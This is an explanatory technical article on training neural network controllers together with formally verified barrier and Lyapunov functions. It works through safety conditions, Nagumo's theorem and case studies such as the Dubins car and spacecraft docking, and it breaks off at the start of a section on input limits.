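# Training neural network controllers together with verified barrier functions

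## What problem does training a controller with a barrier function solve?

A barrier function assigns a number to every state of a system, and the sign of that number separates the states the system can reach from the states it must never enter. Control engineers use barrier functions to prove that a machine stays safe, for example that a car does not leave its lane or that a satellite does not drift into its neighbour. Finding a barrier function by hand is hard, and harder still when the controller is a neural network. Since about 2020, researchers have therefore trained two networks together, one as the controller and one as the barrier function. They then give both to a program that either proves the barrier function valid or returns a state at which the proof fails.

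### The controlled system

The state x of a system is a list of n numbers that describe it at one moment, such as positions, angles and speeds. The input u is a list of m numbers that a driver or a computer can set, such as a steering rate or a motor torque. A differential equation, dx/dt = f(x, u), models how the system moves by giving the rate of change of the state for each x and u. A controller is a rule π that picks the input from the state, u = π(x), and a neural network controller is a neural network used as this rule. Substituting the controller into the equation gives the closed-loop system, dx/dt = f(x, π(x)), whose motion depends only on its current state. Both f and π must be locally Lipschitz (near any given point, their outputs change at most in proportion to the change in their inputs), which guarantees exactly one trajectory from each starting state.

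*Learning Safe Neural Network Controllers with Barrier Certificates* (Zhao, Zeng and colleagues, 2020) uses a car as its running example. The car drives at a constant speed of 1 and has to follow a straight line. Its state consists of its distance y from the line and the angle θ between its heading and the line. These change according to dy/dt = sin θ and dθ/dt = −u, where u is the steering input. The controller is a neural network with one hidden layer of five neurons.

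A safety problem also needs three sets of states. The domain X_D holds every state that the model covers, here |y| ≤ 6 and |θ| ≤ 7π/10 (126 degrees). The initial set X_I holds the states in which the car may start, |y| ≤ 1 and |θ| ≤ π/16 (about 11 degrees). The unsafe set X_U holds every state in the domain with |y| > 5 or |θ| > π/2, so a car in X_U has either left a lane ten units wide or turned to face backwards. The closed-loop system is safe if no trajectory that starts in X_I ever reaches X_U. This definition covers a trajectory only while it remains in the domain, which is enough here because the unsafe states surround the permitted rectangle, so the car cannot leave the domain without first entering X_U.

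### Forward invariance and the barrier

Some states outside X_U are still unsafe, because no allowed control input can keep the system from entering X_U. For example, a car at y = 4.9 with θ = 1.4 radians (80 degrees) is still in its lane but heading almost straight out of it. Suppose the steering input cannot exceed 3, a limit that Zhao and colleagues put on one of their controllers. Even steering as hard as it can, the car drifts another 0.28 units sideways before it runs parallel to the lane, which puts it at y = 5.18, outside the lane.

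A safety proof therefore needs a smaller region that no trajectory leaves once it has started inside. Such a region is called a forward invariant set, and *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) defines a system as safe with respect to a set if the set is forward invariant. On a map with y across and θ up, an arrow at each point can show the direction in which the closed loop moves the state. If the arrows point inwards at every point of a closed curve around the box of initial states, a state that starts inside the curve can never leave. If the curve also encloses no unsafe states, the system is safe.

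The curve on the map is the zero-level set of a barrier function B, meaning the states where B(x) = 0 (a surface when there are more than two state variables). B is positive on unsafe states, at most zero on initial states, and cannot rise through zero along a trajectory. A trajectory that starts in an initial state therefore never reaches an unsafe one, as Prajna and Jadbabaie (2004) show in *Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems Using Barrier Certificates*. Once someone has proved these properties, the states with B(x) ≤ 0 make up the certified region.

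Sign conventions for barrier functions vary. Ames and colleagues use a function h that is non-negative on the safe set, so h = −B. Below, the certified region is always where B(x) ≤ 0, even when the original work used the opposite sign.

To check that B cannot rise through zero, we need its rate of change along the trajectory, called the Lie derivative. This is the dot product of the gradient of B and the velocity of the state. We can calculate it at a single state from f, π and B, without computing the trajectory.

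A hand-made function for the lane, B(y, θ) = y²/16 + θ² − 1, shows the calculation. It is negative on the whole initial box and positive on all unsafe states, and its zero-level set is an ellipse that crosses the axes at y = ±4 and θ = ±1. Its Lie derivative is (y/8) sin θ − 2θu. The state y = 3.2, θ = 0.6 lies on the ellipse, and the Lie derivative there is 0.226 − 1.2u. If the controller drives straight on (u = 0), B rises and the car crosses the barrier. If it steers back with u = 0.5, B falls at a rate of 0.37 and the car stays inside. The controller must also keep the car inside at every other point of the ellipse. At y = 4, θ = 0, the car runs parallel to the lane and the Lie derivative is zero whatever the steering, so this B would fail any test that requires a strict fall.

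With two state variables, an engineer can draw the curve and adjust it. In general, though, designing such functions by hand takes a good deal of intuition and luck even in the best case, according to the survey *Safe Control with Learned Certificates* (Dawson, Gao and Fan, 2022). Neural networks are attractive here because they can represent functions of almost any shape.

### One controller, or any controller

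A barrier certificate is a barrier function proved valid for a system with one fixed controller, so the proof no longer applies if the controller changes. A control barrier function only requires that some permitted input satisfy the safety condition at each state, and this requirement doesn't depend on which controller is in use.

Engineers use control barrier functions mostly as filters. Ames and colleagues start from an existing controller that may be good at its task without being safe. At each instant they solve a small optimisation problem, a quadratic program, to find the input closest to the controller's choice that satisfies the barrier condition. On the ellipse at y = 3.2, θ = 0.6, any steering input of about 0.19 or more satisfies it. If the controller chooses 0.5, the filter leaves the input unchanged. If the controller chooses 0, the filter raises the input to about 0.19. *Safety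 Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) applies control barrier functions to a real aircraft, the VISTA F-16 jet.

Ames and colleagues also prove a converse. Suppose a closed and bounded region is defined by a smooth function whose gradient does not vanish on the boundary. If any controller keeps the region forward invariant, the function is a control barrier function on it. So the condition does not rule out any such region that a controller could keep forward invariant.

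The filter has to solve an optimisation problem at every control step, and that problem must have a solution within the actuator limits. A trained controller with its own certificate only has to evaluate a network. Abate (2025) makes the same distinction in *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems*. One family of methods searches for a function for which a valid action always exists, and works out the actions afterwards. The other synthesises an explicit feedback law together with its certificate and verifies the two as a pair. Joint training, as used here, belongs to the second family, though the two families share many techniques for training and checking the networks.

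### Why simulation and late checks fall short

Simulating a controller is a sensible check, but it cannot guarantee safety. Zhao and colleagues plot 50 simulated trajectories of their car from random initial states. The plot covers only 50 of infinitely many possible starting states, each for a limited time. It would miss an unsafe starting state that lies between two tested ones, or a slow drift that reaches the edge of the lane after the simulation ends. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on checking control systems with a neural network verifier, argues that in safety-critical settings, empirical testing alone cannot provide the guarantees that deployment requires.

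Reachability analysis computes a set that encloses the trajectories from every starting point in the initial set. According to Zhao and colleagues, however, it can usually verify safety only up to a finite time, and the approximation error may explode as the computation proceeds. The conditions on a barrier function concern states and velocities rather than time, so if they hold, they guarantee safety for all time.

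Suppose an engineer trains a controller first and looks for a barrier certificate afterwards. If the search succeeds, the controller is proven safe. A failed search is much less informative because it has several possible causes. The controller may really let the car out of its lane from some rare state, in which case no barrier function exists. The controller may be safe while the candidate functions are too simple to show it. Or both may be fine and the verifier's approximations too coarse. Even when the engineer knows the controller is at fault, a failed search doesn't show how to change its weights. Zhao and colleagues take a different approach for this reason, arguing that certifying an existing controller is not an effective way to build one. Dawson and colleagues similarly object that checks run only after training do little to guide it.

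### Training both networks together

Joint training uses the safety condition to train the controller as well as the barrier network. The Lie derivative depends on the barrier network through the gradient of B and on the controller through the velocity of the state. In the lane example, driving straight on at y = 3.2, θ = 0.6 gives a Lie derivative of +0.226, which violates the safety condition. Training can fix this by making the controller steer harder at that state or by reshaping B to move its zero-level set. Gradient descent on a loss that penalises violations adjusts both networks at once.

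Some evidence from the related problem of stability suggests that the extra freedom helps. In 2019 Chang, Roohi and Gao jointly trained a controller and a Lyapunov function, which decreases along every trajectory towards an equilibrium and so proves that the system settles there. Dawson and colleagues report that the joint method certified a larger region than either training the function for a fixed, classically designed controller or using an older method based on polynomials. This is a reason to expect the same for safety, though the comparison did not involve barrier functions.

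Training for safety alone can also produce a poor controller. The first car controller that Zhao and colleagues verified kept the car within its bounds of ±5 but far from the line it was supposed to follow. They had to widen the safety margin and then add more terms to the loss before the car settled on the line.

Training alternates between a learner and a verifier. The learner fits both networks on a finite set of sampled states until they satisfy the conditions at those states. The verifier then searches the whole domain for a state that violates a condition, often with an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical and arithmetic constraints can be satisfied. If the verifier can show that no such state exists, the proof is complete. If it finds one, that counterexample is added to the training data and the learner runs again. Abate calls the pairing of an imprecise learner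 with a formal verifier unintuitive, and notes that it works on a surprising range of problems. Zhao and colleagues used a simpler variant in 2020. When the solver rejected a pair of networks, they trained the pair further with larger tolerances in the loss. Neither version is guaranteed to produce a proof.

### A short history

The mathematics behind barrier functions dates from the 1940s, when Nagumo gave necessary and sufficient conditions for a set to be invariant, based on how a function changes at the set's boundary. Mathematicians later rediscovered the result more than once. The idea had already been used to test models against data when Prajna and Jadbabaie applied it to verifying engineered systems in 2004. They used convex optimisation to compute polynomial barrier certificates for hybrid systems, which mix continuous motion with sudden jumps. Their 2007 paper, *A Framework for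 Worst-Case and Stochastic Safety Verification Using Barrier Certificates*, extended the method to random systems, where the certificate bounds the probability of reaching the unsafe set.

Those certificates applied to systems with no controller or a fixed one. Control barrier functions extended them to systems whose control input is still to be chosen. A first definition appeared in 2007, and from 2014 Ames and co-workers developed the version now in general use, which applies a looser condition throughout the safe set and can be included in a quadratic program.

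A proposal to use neural networks for Lyapunov functions dates from 1994, but according to Dawson and colleagues, the early work stayed small and the subject revived only when interest in neural networks surged in the mid-2010s. In 2018, Richards, Berkenkamp and Krause trained a Lyapunov network for a pendulum with a given controller. Chang, Roohi and Gao followed with joint training in 2019. In 2020, Zhao and colleagues trained a controller and a barrier function together, with case studies that included a pendulum, a bicycle and the car.

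Since then, most of the difficulty has been in verification. Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, identify proving that a trained network is valid as the main computational bottleneck, which limits both network size and the number of state variables. Stability poses a similar problem. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) still describes jointly synthesizing and formally certifying the two networks as challenging.

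## What must be proved for safety, and how does that differ from proving stability?

A safety proof has to establish three facts about the barrier function B, and only one of them involves the motion of the system. Zhao and colleagues use the following conditions for a closed-loop system with domain X_D, initial set X_I and unsafe set X_U:

- B(x) ≤ 0 at every state in X_I.
- B(x) > 0 at every state in X_U.
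- dB/dt < 0 at every state in X_D where B(x) = 0.

Here dB/dt is the Lie derivative.

To see why these conditions suffice, suppose that a trajectory starts in X_I and reaches X_U at some time T without leaving the domain. Then B starts at or below zero and ends above zero. Because B changes continuously along the trajectory, there is a last time t* before T at which B = 0, and B is positive from then until T. B therefore cannot be decreasing at t*. But the derivative condition requires B to decrease there, so no such trajectory exists, however large T is.

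### Why a non-positive derivative is not enough

If the derivative condition is relaxed to dB/dt ≤ 0 where B = 0, a trajectory can leave the region B ≤ 0, even in a system with one state variable. Let dx/dt = 1 and B = x³, so the region is x ≤ 0. The Lie derivative is 3x², which is zero at x = 0, the only state where B = 0, so the relaxed condition holds. But a trajectory that starts at x = −1 reaches zero after one unit of time and then leaves the region.

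The function B = x describes the same region, and its Lie derivative is 1 at x = 0, so it detects the crossing. The gradient of x³ vanishes at zero, so its Lie derivative there is zero whatever the velocity. The strict condition rules out a gradient that vanishes on the boundary, because a zero gradient can never give a negative Lie derivative.

Nagumo proved the strict version in 1942: no trajectory leaves the region where a function is at most zero if the function is falling wherever it equals zero. *Translation of Nagumo's Foundational Work on Barrier Functions* (Menner and Lavretsky, 2024) provides the paper in English. Nagumo used one-sided rates of change, so the function doesn't have to be differentiable, which is useful for neural networks with kinks.

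### Nagumo's theorem and the gradient condition

The result that control engineers now call Nagumo's theorem allows the non-strict inequality if B is continuously differentiable and its gradient is non-zero wherever B = 0. The region B ≤ 0 is then forward invariant if and only if dB/dt ≤ 0 at every state where B = 0, so one boundary state with dB/dt > 0 is enough to show that the region is not invariant.

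Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* that the gradient condition comes from a theorem covering any closed set. The theorem requires the velocity at each boundary point to lie in the tangent cone, the directions that run along the boundary or into the set. This cone is hard to compute for an arbitrary set, but where the gradient of B is non-zero, it consists of the directions v for which the gradient of B times v is at most zero. The formula can fail where the gradient is zero. For example, the region x ≤ 0 has a tangent cone at zero containing only v ≤ 0, but with B = x³ the formula gives 0 · v ≤ 0, which every v satisfies, including the outward velocity of 1.

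This condition is easy to forget. Ames and colleagues note that the earlier paper behind their main theorem did not state it explicitly, even though the proof relied on it. *Neural Certificates for Safe Control Policies* (2020) omits it when summarising Nagumo's theorem, and describes a non-positive derivative on the boundary as necessary and sufficient for invariance, which the x³ example contradicts.

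The theorem also requires the closed loop to be Lipschitz. For dx/dt = 2√|x| and B = x, the gradient of B is 1 and its Lie derivative at x = 0 is zero, so the theorem's other two conditions hold. But x(t) = t² is a solution that starts at zero and leaves the set where B ≤ 0. The square root is infinitely steep at zero, so the system is not Lipschitz there, and more than one trajectory can start from that state.

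Some functions satisfy Nagumo's theorem but fail the strict test. One is the car's ellipse, B = y²/16 + θ² − 1, which fails the strict test at y = 4, θ = 0 but has a non-zero gradient there. If the car steers with u = y/16 + θ, the Lie derivative is negative everywhere on the ellipse except at the two points with θ = 0, where it is zero, so the ellipse is invariant. Adding yθ/8 to B tilts the ellipse so that it also passes the strict test. At y = 4, θ = 0, the Lie derivative is then −0.5u, which is −0.125 for the same controller.

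For trained networks, the strict condition is usually more practical because it needs no separate check of the gradient and gives the verifier a margin.

### A condition for the whole region

The boundary condition leaves the behaviour of B in the interior unconstrained. Control barrier functions in their modern form instead bound the Lie derivative throughout the region:

dB/dt ≤ −αB, with α a positive constant.

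Inside the region, B is negative, so the right-hand side is positive and B may rise, but the maximum rate falls to zero as B approaches zero. With α = 1, B may rise at a rate of up to 2 where B = −2, up to 0.1 where B = −0.1, and not at all where B = 0. The condition is therefore the same as Nagumo's on the zero-level set.

If the inequality also holds just outside the region, the proof is short and doesn't need the gradient condition. The inequality means that e^(αt) B never increases along a trajectory, so B at time t is at most its starting value times e^(−αt). A trajectory that starts with B ≤ 0 therefore keeps B ≤ 0, and one that a disturbance pushes slightly outside, where B is positive, moves back towards the region. Ames and colleagues consider this useful in practice because noise and modelling errors will sometimes push a real system out.

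Many papers allow α to be any increasing function that is zero at zero, but the x³ example can then satisfy the condition even though it is unsafe. For dx/dt = 1 and B = x³, choose α(r) = 3r^(2/3). At any state x ≤ 0, B rises at a rate of 3x², which is exactly the rate the condition allows. The condition therefore holds on the whole region, yet the trajectory still leaves it. Wang and colleagues prevent this by requiring either a non-zero gradient on the boundary or that the condition hold on an open set containing the region. The definition in Vertovec and colleagues includes neither requirement, but the formula they verify uses a constant multiple, α(r) = cr, and x³ fails that condition.

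*ReLU Barrier Functions for Nonlinear Systems with Constrained Control* (2026) proves that two constants, one for states inside the region and one for states outside, can certify any invariant set that a more general α could. The result assumes limits on the slope of α at zero, so it does not cover r^(2/3), whose slope there is infinite.

### Discrete time

A computer usually updates a controller at fixed intervals, and many papers model the system the same way. The closed loop is then a map F from each state to the next. The invariance condition is that B(F(x)) ≤ 0 whenever B(x) ≤ 0. This condition compares only values of B, so it involves no gradient and B may have jumps. The discrete-time counterpart of the −αB condition is B(F(x)) ≤ (1 − γ)B(x), with γ between 0 and 1. Wang and colleagues derive it from the continuous condition. For a constant α and a time step Δt, the factor 1 − γ is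 e^(−αΔt), which is about 0.95 for α = 1 and Δt = 0.05.

The discrete condition must be checked over the whole region, because a state can jump over the boundary without landing on it. With steps of 0.1, the system that moves steadily to the right goes from x = −0.05 to x = 0.05. B = x³ changes from negative to positive, so the discrete condition detects the failure that the continuous condition missed. However, the proof covers only the sampled moments, and Wang and colleagues advise also considering safety between adjacent time steps.

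### The Lyapunov conditions

A proof of stability starts from an equilibrium, a state at which the closed loop stands still. A Lyapunov function V must be zero at the equilibrium and positive everywhere else, and it must decrease along every trajectory in the region except at the equilibrium. Any set V ≤ c that fits inside the region is then forward invariant, and every trajectory in it converges to the equilibrium. In discrete time, the decrease condition is V(F(x)) < V(x).

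| | Barrier function B | Lyapunov function V |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | Not needed | Needed, at a known state |
| Condition on values | B ≤ 0 on initial states, B > 0 on unsafe states | V = 0 at the equilibrium, V > 0 elsewhere |
| Condition on motion | dB/dt < 0 where B = 0, or dB/dt ≤ −αB throughout the region | dV/dt < 0 everywhere except at the equilibrium |
| What it proves | No trajectory from an initial state reaches an unsafe one | Trajectories that start near enough converge to the equilibrium |
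| Trivial solution | B = 1 everywhere, if nothing enforces the condition on initial states | V = 0 everywhere, if the inequalities are not strict |

The trivial solutions matter because training will find them if the loss allows it. A barrier function that is positive everywhere has no zero-level set, so the derivative condition holds because there are no states to test, and the certified region is empty. Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024) warn of this in their work on spacecraft docking, *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates*. If the training data contain too few states from the initial set, the network can learn to assign high values almost everywhere, which leaves few states where its value must decrease.

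A Lyapunov network V can become nearly flat during training. Multiplying a valid V by one billionth keeps it mathematically valid, but makes its decrease too small to check numerically. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* discourages this with a loss term that pushes V to grow with distance from the equilibrium.

### Safe but not stable

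A system with one state variable shows that safety and stability are different properties. Let dx/dt = x + u. Without control, any nonzero state moves away from zero. The controller u = −x³ gives dx/dt = x − x³. Take B = x² − 4, so B ≤ 0 exactly on the interval [−2, 2]. The Lie derivative of B is 2x(x − x³) = 2x² − 2x⁴, which equals −24 at x = 2 and x = −2, the only states where B = 0. Because the derivative is negative there, the interval is forward invariant, and the system is safe for any initial set inside it and any unsafe set outside it.

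The equilibrium at zero is nevertheless unstable. Close to zero, x³ is negligible and dx/dt is roughly x, so a small push grows. Every trajectory that starts between 0 and 2 converges to x = 1, and every one that starts between −2 and 0 converges to x = −1. No Lyapunov function exists for the equilibrium at zero, because it would prove that nearby trajectories converge to zero.

The example also shows why requiring B to fall everywhere would be a mistake. At x = 0.5, B rises at a rate of 0.375 as the state moves away from zero, which is harmless. With α = 1, the condition dB/dt ≤ −αB accepts this rise because it allows a rate of up to 3.75 at that state. With α = 0.1, the condition is too strict because at x = 0.7 it allows a rate of only 0.35, while B rises at 0.50.

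Turning a Lyapunov function into a barrier function is easier than the reverse. The controller u = −2x gives dx/dt = −x, and V = x² falls at a rate of 2x². Subtracting 4 turns V into a barrier function for the same interval, with a Lie derivative of −8 at the boundary. This works for any Lyapunov function with a level set that separates the initial states from the unsafe ones. Ames and colleagues consider this too restrictive as a general way to prove safety, because it also makes every smaller level set invariant. A robot that patrols a building has no equilibrium to converge to, but a barrier function can still be used to prove that it stays away from the stairs.

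*Converse Barrier Functions via Lyapunov Functions* (2020) describes how to build a Lyapunov function V from a barrier function B, by setting V to zero inside the certified region and to B outside it. V proves convergence to the region as a whole, but not to any one state within it.

### What a verifier has to check

Lyapunov proofs are difficult at the equilibrium because V stops decreasing there. For V = x² and dx/dt = −x, at x = 0.001 the value of V is 0.000001 and its rate of change is −0.000002. At x = 0 both are exactly zero. Many verifiers compute bounds over small boxes of states, and no such method can prove a strict decrease on a box that contains the equilibrium. Splitting the box does not help, since one of the pieces still contains the equilibrium. The structured-Lyapunov work of 2026 follows common practice and leaves a small neighbourhood of the equilibrium out of the check.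 Under suitable further conditions, the resulting proof can show that trajectories end up close to the equilibrium, but not that they converge to it.

An equilibrium inside the certified region does not cause this problem for a barrier function. In the example with u = −x³, the Lie derivative at x = 0 is zero, and the condition with α = 1 requires only that it be at most 4. At the boundary, the condition holds with a margin of 24.

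The boundary where a strict barrier condition applies is hard to find because it depends on the network and moves whenever training changes a weight. Suppose training changes the constant in B = x² − 4 from 4 to 0.9. The gradient stays the same at every state, but the zero-level set moves to about x = ±0.95, where the Lie derivative is +0.18. The new interval is not invariant, because trajectories leave it on their way to ±1. A Lyapunov check, by contrast, can run over a fixed region chosen in advance, with the level c computed afterwards.

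A verifier usually cannot compute exactly where a network B equals zero. Instead, it can divide the domain into boxes, bound B on each, and discard every box whose bounds exclude zero. It then has to prove that dB/dt is negative on the remaining boxes. If the bounds on B are loose, these include boxes that the surface B = 0 never touches. In the scalar example, a box around x = 0.5 could remain for this reason, and the positive dB/dt there would look like a violation even though B is far from zero.

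The version with −αB avoids the search for a surface. Vertovec and colleagues check that each state in the safe set either lies outside the certified region or satisfies the derivative inequality, and that every unsafe state lies outside the region. The verifier must then prove the inequality over a volume instead of a thin surface, and training must produce a network that satisfies it throughout that volume.

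### Which conditions can the network satisfy by design?

The verifier has less to check if the network's design guarantees some conditions for any values of its weights. Recent Lyapunov work does this for positivity. The main design in the 2026 paper is V(x) = ½‖G(x) − G(0)‖², with the equilibrium at x = 0. G is a network constructed so that the distance between two outputs is always between μ and ν times the distance between their inputs, for fixed positive numbers μ and ν. V is therefore zero at the equilibrium and between μ²‖x‖²/2 and ν²‖x‖²/2 everywhere, so only the decrease condition is left to verify.

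The experiments covered two discrete-time systems with two state variables each, and five training runs per design. On an inverted pendulum, the structured network certified a region with an average area of 132, against 60 for a simple quadratic function and 40 for an ordinary network of similar size. It passed verification at the first attempt in every run, while the ordinary network needed 5.4 rounds on average. Positivity alone doesn't explain the gain, because an ordinary network corrected to be positive averaged only 25 and needed more rounds than the uncorrected one. The limits on how steep and how flat V can be seem to matter more. On the second system, a vehicle following a circular path, the structured network's advantage over the quadratic function was small (13.6 against 12.1). When the researchers extended the checks beyond the training region without retraining, the quadratic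 function reached 55.8 and the structured network 24.2.

For a barrier function, both conditions on values can be built in. Let d(x) be a function that is positive exactly on the unsafe states. For the lane, this is the larger of |y| − 5 and |θ| − π/2. Let w(x) be the distance from x to the initial set, and let N be any neural network. Then define

B(x) = d(x) + w(x) · max(0, N(x)).

On unsafe states, B is at least d, which is positive there. On initial states, w is zero, so B equals d, which is not positive there. Both conditions hold whatever the weights of N, but B now has kinks, which complicate the derivative condition.

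The derivative condition can't be built in this way, because it depends on the dynamics and the controller. For example, the car at y = 4.9 and θ = 1.4 cannot turn in time, but d is −0.1 there, so training has to make N raise B above zero. A safety filter comes closest to enforcing the derivative condition by design, if a permitted input exists at every state.

Mandal and colleagues use a cruder approach that works in discrete time. They override the network's output with a fixed high value on unsafe states and a fixed low value on goal states, and call the result a filtered certificate. The jumps in value would invalidate a continuous-time proof, but they are harmless when the conditions only compare values. This shifts part of the verifier's work to showing that no step from the certified region lands in an unsafe state.

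In their spacecraft task, the controller had to dock without exceeding a speed limit that depended on distance. The state had two positions and two velocities. With a limit of 12 hours per run, the unfiltered certificates succeeded in one of 25 runs, and only for the smallest starting area. The filtered ones succeeded for starting positions up to 3 metres from the target along each axis.

### Reaching a goal while avoiding danger

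A controller can be safe without ever reaching the goal, and a stable one can pass through unsafe states on the way there. The certificates in the spacecraft task prove that the controller avoids unsafe states and reaches the goal, using one function V and constants α > β and ε > 0 (this α is a threshold, unrelated to the rate in −αB). V is at most β on initial states and at least α on unsafe states. From every non-goal state where V ≤ β, the next step lowers V by at least ε.

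The proof combines the two arguments. V starts at or below β and only falls, so it never reaches α and the trajectory never reaches an unsafe state. V also has a lower bound, so it can't keep falling by ε forever, and the trajectory must enter the goal after finitely many steps. Subtracting β from V gives an ordinary barrier function with its threshold at zero. The decrease condition does not apply inside the goal, which is a whole set of states, so the certificate avoids the numerical trouble that Lyapunov proofs have at an equilibrium.

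The guaranteed arrival time can be very loose. Mandal and colleagues use β = 1 and ε = 10⁻⁷, and give goal states the value −10. If V never goes below −10, the proof allows up to 110 million steps. In their simulations, the fastest controllers docked in about 50 steps on average. The conditions also don't restrict steps taken from goal states, so the guarantee ends on arrival. That is fine for docking, but a drone that must hover at its destination needs an additional proof that it stays there.

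Even the filtered certificates failed for larger starting areas, so Mandal and colleagues chained several together. Each controller brings the spacecraft into the region that the next certificate covers. With five stages, they took under six hours to certify starting positions up to 11 metres away along each axis.

In principle, one certificate can cover both safety and stability. *Lyapunov-Barrier Characterization of Robust Reach-Avoid-Stay Specifications for Hybrid Systems* (2022) proves that if a system robustly reaches its target, stays there and avoids unsafe states, then a combined Lyapunov-barrier function for it must exist, under natural assumptions on the target and initial sets. The theorem does not guarantee that a network of a given size can represent that function, or that training will find it.

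## How are the controller and the barrier function trained together?

Training turns each of the three safety conditions into a penalty and adjusts the weights of both networks until the total penalty reaches zero. Zhao and colleagues set up such penalties for a controller and a barrier network in 2020, and their car example still illustrates each part well.

### The sampled loss

The learner works on finite sets of states: S_I from the initial set, S_U from the unsafe set and S_D from the whole domain. It doesn't simulate any trajectories, because every condition concerns a single state. Each condition supplies one kind of term:

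- At each state in S_I: max(0, B(x) + ε₁).
- At each state in S_U: max(0, −B(x) + ε₂).
- At each state in S_D with |B(x)| ≤ ε₄: max(0, dB/dt + ε₃).

The loss is a weighted sum of hinge terms, with one weight for each kind of term. A hinge term is zero if its condition holds with a margin of at least ε, and otherwise it grows in proportion to the shortfall. The third kind of term covers a thin belt around the zero-level set because a sampled state almost never lies exactly on it.

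For the hand-made lane ellipse B = y²/16 + θ² − 1, with ε₃ = 0.01, the Lie derivative at y = 3.2, θ = 0.6 is 0.226 if the car drives straight, so the term is 0.226 + 0.01 = 0.236. If the car steers with u = 0.5, the term is zero.

The tolerances ε₁, ε₂ and ε₃ make training stricter than the conditions require. If a sampled state satisfies its condition by a margin, nearby states probably satisfy it too, but this does not prove that the condition holds between samples.

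### How one violation changes both networks

The Lie derivative is ∇B(x) · f(x, π(x)), so by the chain rule a violation sends a gradient to each network:

- To the controller's weights: ∇B · (∂f/∂u) · (the gradient of π with respect to its weights).
- To the barrier network's weights: f · (the gradient of ∇B with respect to its weights).

In the car's dynamics, u appears only in dθ/dt = −u, so the factor ∇B · (∂f/∂u) is −∂B/∂θ. On the ellipse at θ = 0.6, this factor is −1.2. Steering harder lowers the loss there, so gradient descent adjusts the controller to steer harder.

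At y = 4, θ = 0, ∂B/∂θ is zero, so the controller receives no gradient. The Lie derivative is zero whatever the steering, so with ε₃ = 0.01 the penalty is 0.01, and only a change in B can remove it. Suppose B has an extra term a·yθ with a trainable coefficient a, currently zero. This term changes at a rate of a(θ sin θ − yu), which is −4au at this state. If the car steers with u = 0.25 there, raising a lowers the Lie derivative, so gradient descent raises a. This tilts the ellipse, and at a = 1/8 it becomes the tilted ellipse that passes the strict test.

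The controller's gradient contains ∂f/∂u, so training requires a differentiable model of the system. According to *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026), most methods for learning neural control barrier certificates assume full knowledge of the system. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) extends joint training to systems driven by random noise, again by backpropagating through the closed-loop dynamics.

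### The Dubins car

Zhao and colleagues used the Dubins car. Their five-neuron controller and their barrier network, which had one hidden layer of ten neurons, had 62 trainable parameters in total. The controller used the standard activation max(0, x). The barrier network had to have a gradient at every state, so its neurons used a smooth curve that differs from max(0, x) by at most 0.01.

The training data was a grid of 256 by 256 states sampled from the domain, about 0.05 apart in y and 0.02 in θ. Training ran for up to 100 passes over the data. If the loss had not reached zero by then, training restarted from new random weights, up to a fixed number of times.

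They first set ε₁, ε₂ and ε₃ to zero and ε₄ to 0.01, but the verifier, an SMT solver, did not accept the resulting controller and barrier function. They then raised ε₃ to 0.01 and trained the same networks further, and the solver proved the new pair valid. On a laptop, five training runs took between 15 and 65 seconds each, and the proof took about 8 seconds.

They applied the same program to four more systems:

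| System | State variables | Tolerances ε₁, ε₂, ε₃ of the verified pair | Average training time | Verification time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dubins car | 2 | 0, 0, 0.01 | 26 seconds | 8 seconds |
| Inverted pendulum | 2 | 0.01, 0, 0.02 | 3.7 minutes | 15 seconds |
| Duffing oscillator (a mass on a stiffening spring) | 2 | 0, 0, 0 | 3.7 minutes | 5 seconds |
| Bicycle | 3 | 0, 0, 0.35 | 13 minutes | 22 minutes |
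| Academic test system | 3 | 0.01, 0.01, 0.15 | 15 minutes | 101 minutes |

The tolerances that worked range from 0 to 0.35. Zhao and colleagues give no rule for choosing one, but they started with small values because these make training faster.

Raising ε₃ does not always help. If the state moves fast, the Lie derivative can be strongly negative even when the motion is almost parallel to the zero-level set. For example, with a velocity of length 100, a gradient of length 1 and an angle of 90.6 degrees between them, the Lie derivative is about −1. The solver approximates the gradient, and a one-degree error in its direction can make the result positive. For the two systems with three state variables, Zhao and colleagues therefore added a fourth term based on the cosine of this angle, which is the Lie derivative divided by the lengths of the gradient and the velocity. For the bicycle, they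 required the cosine to be at most −0.35, which means an angle of at least 110 degrees.

### A safe controller that tracked badly

The first verified car controller kept to its lane but stayed far from the line. Zhao and colleagues' loss had no term involving the line, so training did not push the controller to bring the car back to it.

They first tried to fix this by raising ε₂ to 0.8 and slightly increasing ε₁ and ε₄. B then had to be at least 0.8 on every sampled unsafe state. The new controller and barrier function also passed verification, and the car tracked the line better but still settled more than 0.5 away from it.

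This can happen because a car driving parallel to the line with u = 0 has sin θ = 0, so neither y nor θ changes. The car is at rest in these two variables even though it is moving along the road, and the barrier conditions allow such a resting point anywhere inside the certified region. Zhao and colleagues added two terms to discourage it. One penalises a closed-loop velocity in y and θ below 0.05 at any sampled state more than 0.1 from the target y = 0, θ = 0, and the other penalises a velocity above 0.001 at the target itself. In simulation, the car with the retrained controller settled on the line. With a radius smaller than 0.1, it arrived sooner but overshot more.

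These terms do not prove stability. A trajectory that circled the target forever would satisfy both, because its velocity would never be small. Tuning the terms produced a neural controller that performed this task about as well as a linear quadratic regulator, a classical linear design.

*Fossil 2.0* (Edwards, Peruffo and Abate, 2023) describes a program that trains controllers and certificates together. The program's loss includes a term that depends only on the controller. This term compares the direction of the closed-loop velocity with the direction of the state, and is lowest when the velocity points straight back to the origin. Users can add a penalty on large inputs. Both terms express preferences that training may violate, and for many systems it has to. For example, when the car is at y = 1, θ = 0, its velocity in these two variables is (0, −u), which is at right angles to the state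 (1, 0) for any steering input u.

### Why input limits tie the two networks together

So far, training could adjust either network as much as needed to correct a violation. Real actuators have limits, and limiting the controller also restricts which regions the barrier function can certify.

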